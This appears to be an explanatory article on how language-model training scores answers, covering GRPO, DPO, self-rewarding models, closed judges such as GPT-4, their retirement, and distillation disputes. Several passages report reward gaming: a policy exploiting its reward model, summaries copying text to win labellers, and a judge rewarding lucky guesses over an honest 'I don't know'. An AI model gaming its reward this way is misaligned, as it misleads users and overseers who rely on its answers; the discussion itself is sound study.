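# Using a language model's own base as its reward model: self-evaluation, its limits, and reliance on closed judges such as GPT-4

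## How training scores a language model's answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token on an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

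In much of that later training, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update to the network's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The source of the score therefore matters. It can be a person, a program that checks for a known answer, a frontier model such as GPT-4 that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, or a model built from the same base as the one being trained.

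### One prompt through a training step

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?", which has one correct answer, and the policy writes four answers that end in 102, 112, 92 and 107.

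Here the ground truth is a correct answer that does not depend on any model's judgment. A simple program can compare each answer with it and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The training algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each reward with the rest of its group:

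$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the advantage of answer $i$, which measures how far the answer is above or below the policy's usual performance on this prompt. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the direction of weight change that would make that answer more likely. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage therefore raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it.

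*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares rewards with the predictions of an additional network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability.

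If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. A mistaken score affects training as much as a correct one. If the checker wrongly accepts 112 as well as the correct answer, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, both accepted answers get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces them equally.

### Learning a score from comparisons

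Most prompts have no correct answer that a program can look up. No calculation can settle which of two summaries is better, for example. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that human raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful. Training therefore usually uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better.

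A reward model learns from such pairs to score answers by itself. Developers commonly take a language model and add a small layer that reads its final internal state and outputs one number. They then fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

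The prompt is $x$, the winning answer is $y_w$, the losing answer is $y_l$, and $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is about 0.13. If the winner scores 2 points lower, the probability falls to 12% and the loss rises to about 2.13.

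Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

Once fitted, the reward model takes the place of the arithmetic check, with one precaution. It learned from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts away from them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and train the policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, to maximise

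$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without this penalty, the policy produced incoherent strings of repeated words.

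The labels in the pairs can come from a judge instead of people. A judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade answers in words, with a score, or by choosing between two. Developers can use its choices to build preference pairs or use its scores directly as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. The mathematics after that step stays the same, so any bias or overconfidence in the judge passes into the training objective.

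### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation also runs backwards: it expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, plus a term that contains only $Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt,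 so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a score that the policy itself defines:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\Big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

Putting this score into the reward-model loss, in place of $r_\phi$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

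Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$. Each step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the reward that the policy defines, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The labels that shape this reward still come from whoever or whatever chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, so DPO is self-judging only if the policy also makes that choice.

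### The first attempt to share a network

The idea of starting the policy and the reward model from the same network dates back to the first use of this kind of training on large language models. Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started both from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because scoring text also requires an understanding of language. Human labellers picked the best of four texts, and the reward model learned to predict their picks. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

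They then tried to combine the policy and the reward model in a single network with two outputs. They hoped that learning to write might improve the judging, that the reward model might stay strong enough that the policy could not exploit it, and that the two could share computation. Several attempts failed, so they kept the models separate. The reward model had at most 60,000 labelled samples to learn from, while the policy went through 2 million episodes, each a prompt and an answer. To keep its ability to judge during that much policy training, the combined network had to pass over the small set of labels many times, and it overfitted, learning those examples too closely to judge new ones well.

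The same experiments also revealed an early problem with human labels. When summarising, the policy trained with the most human feedback copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which did not quite match what the researchers wanted. The researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

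Using a separate reward model trained on human labels became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### What "its own base" can mean

A language model can use its own base as its reward model in three ways. Developers may fine-tune a separate reward model from the same base as the policy. They may freeze a copy of the policy and prompt it to judge. Or they may use a single set of weights to both answer and judge, so that every update changes both skills. The table compares these arrangements with a closed judge, a model whose owner does not release its weights.

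| Arrangement | Who supplies the knowledge | Who supplies the labels | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed judge | Another company's model | The closed judge | The policy; only the owner can change the judge |
| Same-base reward model | The shared base, plus what the labels teach | People, a correctness check or another model | The policy; the reward model too, if developers retrain it |
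| Frozen copy of the policy | The policy as it stood at the time of copying | The copy, following a grading prompt | The policy only |
| One set of weights | The policy as it stands now | The policy, often with some outside labels | Answering and judging together |

*DeepSeekMath* used a reward model that shared a base with its policy. The policy began as DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, and the reward model was trained from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B. The reward model's training labels were based on whether an answer was correct, not on either model's judgment. DeepSeek also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise an improved policy. *Cooper* (2025) updates both models within each training step and gives the reward model a reference answer.

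The cleanest early test of a frozen copy as the judge comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They prompted a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to rate answers from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Yet on a set of summary pairs where human labellers had been confident, this judge agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. A scorer can evidently be wrong quite often and still improve a policy, at least on a matter of taste such as helpfulness.

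*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, uses an intermediate arrangement in which the critic is a copy of the policy, updated only occasionally. The critic's judgments are added to a reward for the correct outcome, so they mainly distinguish between lines of reasoning that earn the same outcome reward.

Ziegler and colleagues failed to make a single set of weights both write answers and score them, but later work has succeeded. In the best-known example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model writes answers and marks them out of 5. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained both writing and scoring answers in one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba. Some of the training problems had checkable answers. In others, the model scored existing answers whose correct ranking was known, and was rewarded according to how well its own ranking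 agreed. For each open-ended prompt, the model wrote eight answers, scored them itself, and learned from those scores. These prompts were added only after 100 steps, when the model had had some practice at judging.

The resulting model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test graded by the closed model GPT-4o, compared with 42.24 for the same base trained against a separate reward model. Two differences from the 2019 attempt probably helped. The mixture held equal shares of each kind of data, which avoided the earlier imbalance, and the judge generated its scores as ordinary text, which made judging another text-generation task.

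Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the reward model it replaced, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer. However, the 85.15 came from a run without open-ended prompts, in which the model never trained on its own scores. The improvement came from combining outside preference labels with reasoning problems. When they removed the preference labels but kept the self-scoring, the model scored 62.39, not far above the untrained base's 57.22.

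## Relying on GPT-4 and other closed judges

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a few months researchers were paying to have it grade other models' answers. They could send it text and read its judgments, but they could not inspect its weights, keep a copy or stop OpenAI from retiring it. All closed judges have these limits, and how much they matter depends on where in a project researchers use the judge.

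GPT-4 can label preference data before training starts. For UltraFeedback, a widely used data set from 2023, GPT-4 scored four models' answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The company Hugging Face turned the scores into preference pairs, with the top answer as the winner and one of the other three as the loser. It then trained Zephyr 7B on these pairs with DPO, which didn't require GPT-4 because the scores were already saved.

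A judge can also supply rewards during training by scoring each new answer the policy writes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contains a rare public account of this use. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent Claude, Anthropic's closed model, grading tasks with rubrics (lists of criteria for awarding points), which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

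Researchers most often use a closed judge to grade the finished model. AlpacaEval, for example, gives the model a fixed set of instructions, has the judge compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the model's answers win. Even some methods with "self" in their names use a closed model for this grading or for another step.

When the same judge chooses a model's training labels and later grades the model, the grades can be too favorable. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for many open models, including Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct, which share the base Mistral 7B. GPT-4 had chosen Zephyr's training labels and was also the judge on AlpacaEval at the time. Zephyr won 85.8% of its comparisons there, and Mistral 7B Instruct won 75.3%. On tests that a program can check, Zephyr did better on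 a broad knowledge exam (58.6 against 53.0) but worse on school mathematics (28.0 against 36.0) and coding (28.5 against 34.0). GPT-4's double role may explain only part of this pattern, because the two models had different training data, but Zephyr's biggest lead was on the test that GPT-4 graded.

### How GPT-4 became the default

The evidence that persuaded many researchers came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 expert labellers cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

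GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time when ties were left out, while two human labellers agreed 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Chance would give 50% without ties and about 33% with them. So GPT-4 predicted one person's choice about as well as another person could, and it was faster and cheaper than hiring that person.

Zheng and colleagues also found weaknesses that the 85% agreement figure doesn't reflect. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. On a small sample of mathematics questions, it misjudged 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, but only 3 of 20 when it first solved each problem itself and then used that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could often find the right answer yet still be misled by a wrong one when judging without a reference. The headline figures measure agreement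 with people's preferences on mostly open-ended questions, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 judges facts or calculations.

### When the judge changes

The name of a closed model does not always identify one fixed set of weights. Some names are aliases, which the owner can point at a different snapshot. Intermediaries can also swap models. When OpenAI retired several GPT-4 snapshots, Make, a service for automating office tasks, sent its customers' requests to GPT-4.1 instead. Its notice, *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, warned that menus might still display the old name. Any customer using one of those snapshots to grade outputs would have had a different judge, even if the menu still showed the old name.

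In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the effect of such a change on the marking of school essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data, then had 12 models from four providers mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. None of the models came from OpenAI, but they included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same provider, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

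In all five pairs, one model marked more harshly overall than the other, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that upgraded its judge between one year and the next could have recorded a steep decline in students' writing when there had been none. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one cloud service, so changes in how that service ran them may explain part of these differences.

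Sunkavalli had also predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement with human marks stayed the same. That prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. A team that regularly checks its judge against human marks therefore has a fair chance of noticing the change.

A uniform shift in a judge's severity does less harm in training than in marking. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant added to every score cancels. Suppose a judge gives four answers 7, 5, 5 and 3 out of 10, and a harsher successor gives the same answers 6, 4, 4 and 2. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 both times. Preference pairs also stay the same, because the order has not changed. But a team that keeps every answer scoring 5 or more would keep three under the old judge and one under the new. The advantages and preference pairs would change too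 if the new version ranked the answers differently. The audit does not show how often that happens, because its measure of agreement depends on the level of the marks as well as their order.

Benchmarks also change their judges. After preference training, Muennighoff and colleagues' larger model scored above 94% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 18.5% on the second. The second version replaced both the opponent and the judge with GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger model than the original opponent. The 18.5% was also corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, so the two scores are hardly comparable.

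### When the judge disappears

OpenAI has been retiring the GPT-4 family in stages. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, its running list of retirements, and a later update of that list.

| Snapshots | Notice given | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0125-preview | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
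| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

By mid-November 2026 the October group was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. The January group got three months' notice. OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a shorter period.

OpenAI suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements for the snapshots that closed in March 2026. The original GPT-5 closes on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 closes in January 2027, so a team that switched in March needs another judge within ten months. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where developers built and ran graders, to close on November 30, 2026. Customers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a reader who wants to check a published table is unlikely to do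 so.

Microsoft, which also rents out the same models, retires them on a different schedule. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn, standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots ended on March 31, 2026, and other deployment types were to end on October 1.

Whether researchers can repeat a published result after its judge is retired depends on how the judge was used. Preference labels remain usable, so anyone with the UltraFeedback file can rerun DPO on GPT-4's old scores. But nobody can repeat a training run in which a retired judge scored answers as the model produced them, because a new run would produce answers that the judge never saw. Researchers could still recheck the original run from its logs, if those were kept.

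When a benchmark's judge is retired, researchers can still use saved verdicts to check the original arithmetic, but they cannot add a new model to the same table. For example, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when they compared their self-scoring model with a conventionally trained one on AlpacaEval. After January 14, OpenAI's standard service will no longer offer any of the GPT-4o snapshots in the table above. To compare a new model with those two, a researcher would need both models' answers and would have to grade everything again with a different judge, which is impossible if the original team published only averages.

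Sunkavalli lost access to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the audit. The model's provider classed it as a legacy model after it had marked the Portuguese essays, and all 12 of Sunkavalli's test requests then failed. The Portuguese marks remained usable because Sunkavalli had saved every request and response, but the model never marked the English essays.

The audit also tested precautions and found that having each judge mark the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays. Correcting the new judge's marks against a human-marked sample reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points. This corrects the average, but the two judges' marks still differ on individual essays. Comparing the judges directly also requires marks from the old one, so a team has to collect them before the shutdown date.

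In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several customers objected to losing models they had spent a long time fine-tuning, since OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 along with the original. One wrote that they would rather move to stable Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

### Price, privacy and contracts

GPT-4 was much more expensive to use for training rewards than for grading a benchmark. At launch, OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200, each grading costs 4.2 cents. Grading the 160 answers in MT-Bench would then cost about $7. Scoring 1,000 prompts with 64 answers each, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, would take 64,000 gradings and cost about $2,700. A long training run would repeat that many times.

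Comparing answers in pairs multiplies the cost. A group of 64 answers contains 2,016 pairs, and a judge that is sensitive to order should grade each pair twice, once in each order. Prices per token have fallen steeply since 2023, but the training job still requires 400 times as many gradings as the exam.

Each grading request also sends the judge's owner a prompt and an answer, often from an unreleased model. Anthropic states in *Is my data used for model training?* that by default it does not train on commercial customers' inputs or outputs. Under its service terms, it may retain data about the use of certain designated models and review that data for safety.

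Anthropic's accusations show how much a model's owner can learn from the traffic. The company traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected another campaign, which it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. A law-abiding lab's grading traffic also reveals which skills the lab is working on and how well its unreleased model performs.

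Closed judges also come with contractual restrictions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that bars customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's terms for schools have the same clause. OpenAI's terms in the GPT-4 years also banned using output to develop competing models.

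These clauses do not mention grading, and Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* does not mention it either. Anthropic tells customers that they own Claude's outputs and may use them to train models that do not compete with its own, such as sentiment classifiers and summarisation tools. It forbids training general-purpose chatbots on them and also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models".

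On a plain reading, Anthropic's article prohibits training a chatbot on preference labels from Claude, because the labels are outputs and the result is a general-purpose chatbot. A reward model is a harder case because it works like a classifier, which Anthropic allows, but is usually used to train a chatbot. Using Claude only to grade a finished model involves no training, though the article also opens with a broad ban on using the service to "train or develop" AI models without written permission. Someone building a commercial chatbot would want that permission.

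### Is a borrowed judge theft?

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this illicitly, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

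Grading was a small part of what Anthropic described. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, and these included collecting reasoning and rewriting politically sensitive answers as well as grading. Anthropic did not say how many were for grading. Even if each exchange had graded one answer, 150,000 would cover only about 2,300 groups of 64 answers. That is enough for an experiment or for labeling data to train a separate reward model, but it is small for the main source of reward in a large training run.

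Anthropic has since made copying harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, the company estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, the working Claude writes before it answers.

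The reasoning is valuable to copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's finding that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries of it. A grade may be a single digit, so defences that hide reasoning do little to stop someone from collecting grades, and the 90 to 99% figure doesn't measure how much grading continues. Banning accounts does affect grading, and 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of them.

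The defences will also affect some honest users of a judge. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on the affected models and accounts, the service returns an error if a customer edits the earlier part of a conversation and sends it back with Claude's encrypted reasoning attached. A grading script that reuses one long conversation and swaps new answers into the earlier turns would have to stop editing those turns or discard the old reasoning, while a script that starts a new conversation for each answer would be unaffected.

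One argument for treating this kind of use as legitimate is that Anthropic itself, in its February post, described distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objected to fake accounts, breach of terms and access from a country where it does not sell Claude, and grading need not involve any of these. Academic groups had been training openly on GPT-4's labels since 2023. Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, noted that prominent early research on reasoning had also built on a closed model, Google's Gemini. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusations for *Fortune*, described a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

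People also disagree about how much harm distillation does. Anthropic argues that it spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that its own models carry. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation actually contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. Anthropic's argument seems weaker for grading than for copied answers, because a policy trained on grades learns only which of its own attempts Claude rated higher, not how Claude would solve the problem. Accurate grades are still useful to a rival, and a company that paid for Claude's training may reasonably object to providing them, but that objection is commercial and the safety argument adds little to it.

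### Judges with open weights

A team that wants a strong judge without a landlord can download one. An early attempt was Prometheus, which Kim, Shin and colleagues released in 2023. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100,000 graded answers, with written feedback, that GPT-4 had produced. The judge reads a rubric and a reference answer along with the answer it has to grade. On 45 rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human evaluators, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.)

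By 2026 a general-purpose open model could judge respectably without such special training. Sunkavalli's panel included Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and two Llama models from Meta alongside the closed models from Anthropic and Amazon. Every judge's correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so Qwen3-32B was at most 0.09 behind Claude Opus 4.6, one of the panel's most expensive judges. Even 0.56 is a modest correlation, so the small gap reflects the limits of the expensive judges as much as the quality of the cheap ones. The result also comes from a single task, and strong open judges may fall further behind on harder material.

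Having the judge's weights removes several of the problems above. The judge stays the same until its user replaces it, nobody else can withdraw it, and the policy's answers stay on the user's own machines. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the grading. Upgrading is still risky, since moving from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 was one of the five changes that shifted severity in the audit. But the user decides when to upgrade and can run both versions side by side for as long as the comparison takes.

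An open judge trained by a closed one still partly depends on it. Prometheus learned its standards from GPT-4, including any of GPT-4's errors and biases, and judges can favor models related to them. Developers still often recommend an open judge by citing how closely it matches a closed one.

An open judge's rate of agreement with a closed judge doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. Suppose the closed judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the open judge agrees with it on 90% of the set. The open judge is right 70% of the time if all the disagreements fall on questions the closed judge got right, and 90% of the time if they all fall on questions the closed judge got wrong. An open judge that always agreed would repeat all of the closed judge's mistakes. Finding out which judge is better requires comparing both with the ground truth.

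## Building the reward model from the policy's own base

A team that wants to stop paying for a closed judge such as GPT-4 can build its own from the model it is already training. It then needs no outside supplier, pays only for its own computing, and can retrain the judge whenever the policy changes. The judge also has roughly the same knowledge as the policy, which in theory stops it from rewarding claims that the policy has no basis for making. These advantages hold to different degrees, and none of them removes the need for labels.

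### A score or a written verdict

To make a conventional reward model, developers replace a language model's last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a scalar head, a small layer that outputs a single number. The other layers start out identical to those of the original model.

A reward model can also keep both the token layer and the scalar head. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, trained the token layer with the DPO loss and the scalar head with the reward-model loss, on the same pairs. With Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this averaged 74.1% accuracy over five preference data sets, compared with 69.5% for a scalar head alone. With only a scalar head, a base version of Mistral 7B averaged 67.1% and an instruction-tuned version 73.2%. The base version was about as good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones but worse at judging how helpful an answer was.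 Teams that build a reward model from their own base therefore often start from a fine-tuned version of it.

The other kind of judge keeps the token layer and writes its verdict as text. An answer-only judge reads two answers and writes just "A" or "B", while a thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. Either can work with a prompt alone, but training usually makes it much more accurate.

That training needs labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, tested how well a reward model could do without them. Their method, POLAR, takes three continuations of the same text, two by one language model and one by another, and trains the reward model to score the matching pair higher than a mismatched one. Nobody has to decide which continuation is better, so the researchers could generate trillions of tokens of training text from 184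 models and checkpoints. After this stage, the 1.8-billion-parameter version picked the human-preferred answer 66.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on 150,000 human rankings raised that to 74.0%.

Dou and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone "fails to achieve meaningful performance in preference prediction". POLAR sees a good reference answer, and a simple measure of how closely each candidate resembled that reference scored 65.5% on the same test. The pretraining had apparently taught the model little about people's preferences beyond what resemblance captures. The conclusion sounds harsher if POLAR is compared only with guessing, which would score 50%, and a conventional reward model with 20 billion parameters, which scored 66.7%.

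### Independence and cost

As with Prometheus, owning the judge doesn't make a team independent if an outside model supplies the labels. A reward model built from the policy's own base still learns from GPT-4's ratings if it is trained on UltraFeedback. When Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train policies, they took the reference answers from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models, so the policies learned to resemble other companies' models. To avoid outside models, a team needs labels from people, from a correctness check or from its own model.

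A reward model also inherits biases from its base. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

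Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models. It persisted when they trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. A reward model built from the policy's own base probably shares such leanings with the policy, so it is poorly suited to correcting them. A reward model from another base would have different leanings, so a team that used both could at least see where their scores differ.

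The computing resources needed to run a judge depend on its size and on how much text it generates. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a PPO run with four networks of equal size: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model, and the critic, which predicts reward and is not used in GRPO. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference copy can also serve as the judge, so judging takes extra computation but no extra weights.

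Training a conventional reward model can take little compute. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR took 16 GPUs about half an hour, while pretraining it took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary reward model on the same rankings, without the pretraining or the reference answers, and used each model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct. The policy's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 59.7 with the ordinary reward model and to 63.2 with POLAR. The ordinary model thus produced nearly half of POLAR's gain with about 8 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, plus the considerable cost of having people rank the answers.

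### Matching what the policy knows

The argument about knowledge began with fine-tuning rather than reward models. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers, some containing facts it did not know. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about facts it had known. The FLAME paper, from the same year, argued that answers written by people can encourage a model to make things up in this way, because they contain facts new to the model. For factual questions, FLAME instead fine-tuned the model on the model's own answers.

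When the winning answers in a set of preference pairs come from a stronger model, DPO makes the policy more likely to state things it has no knowledge of. This risk comes from the source of the answers, so a judge built from the policy's own base would not reduce it if it picked the same winners.

Even when the policy writes all the answers itself, a judge with more knowledge than the policy can encourage guessing. Suppose the prompt is a question about an obscure scientist's birth year, and the policy answers 1871, 1874, 1879 and "I don't know". The correct year is 1874, so a judge with that knowledge gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, while the honest "I don't know" gets −0.58, the same as the wrong years.

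A judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the policy may do more harm. If all three years look plausible to it and it rewards a definite answer, the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each guess then gets an advantage of +0.58 and the honest answer gets −1.73. Such a judge helps only if it recognizes that it doesn't know the year and marks the guesses down. A rule that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer would also discourage guessing, but a judge can apply it reliably only if it can spot wrong answers, so a judge that knows more than the policy is a better choice.

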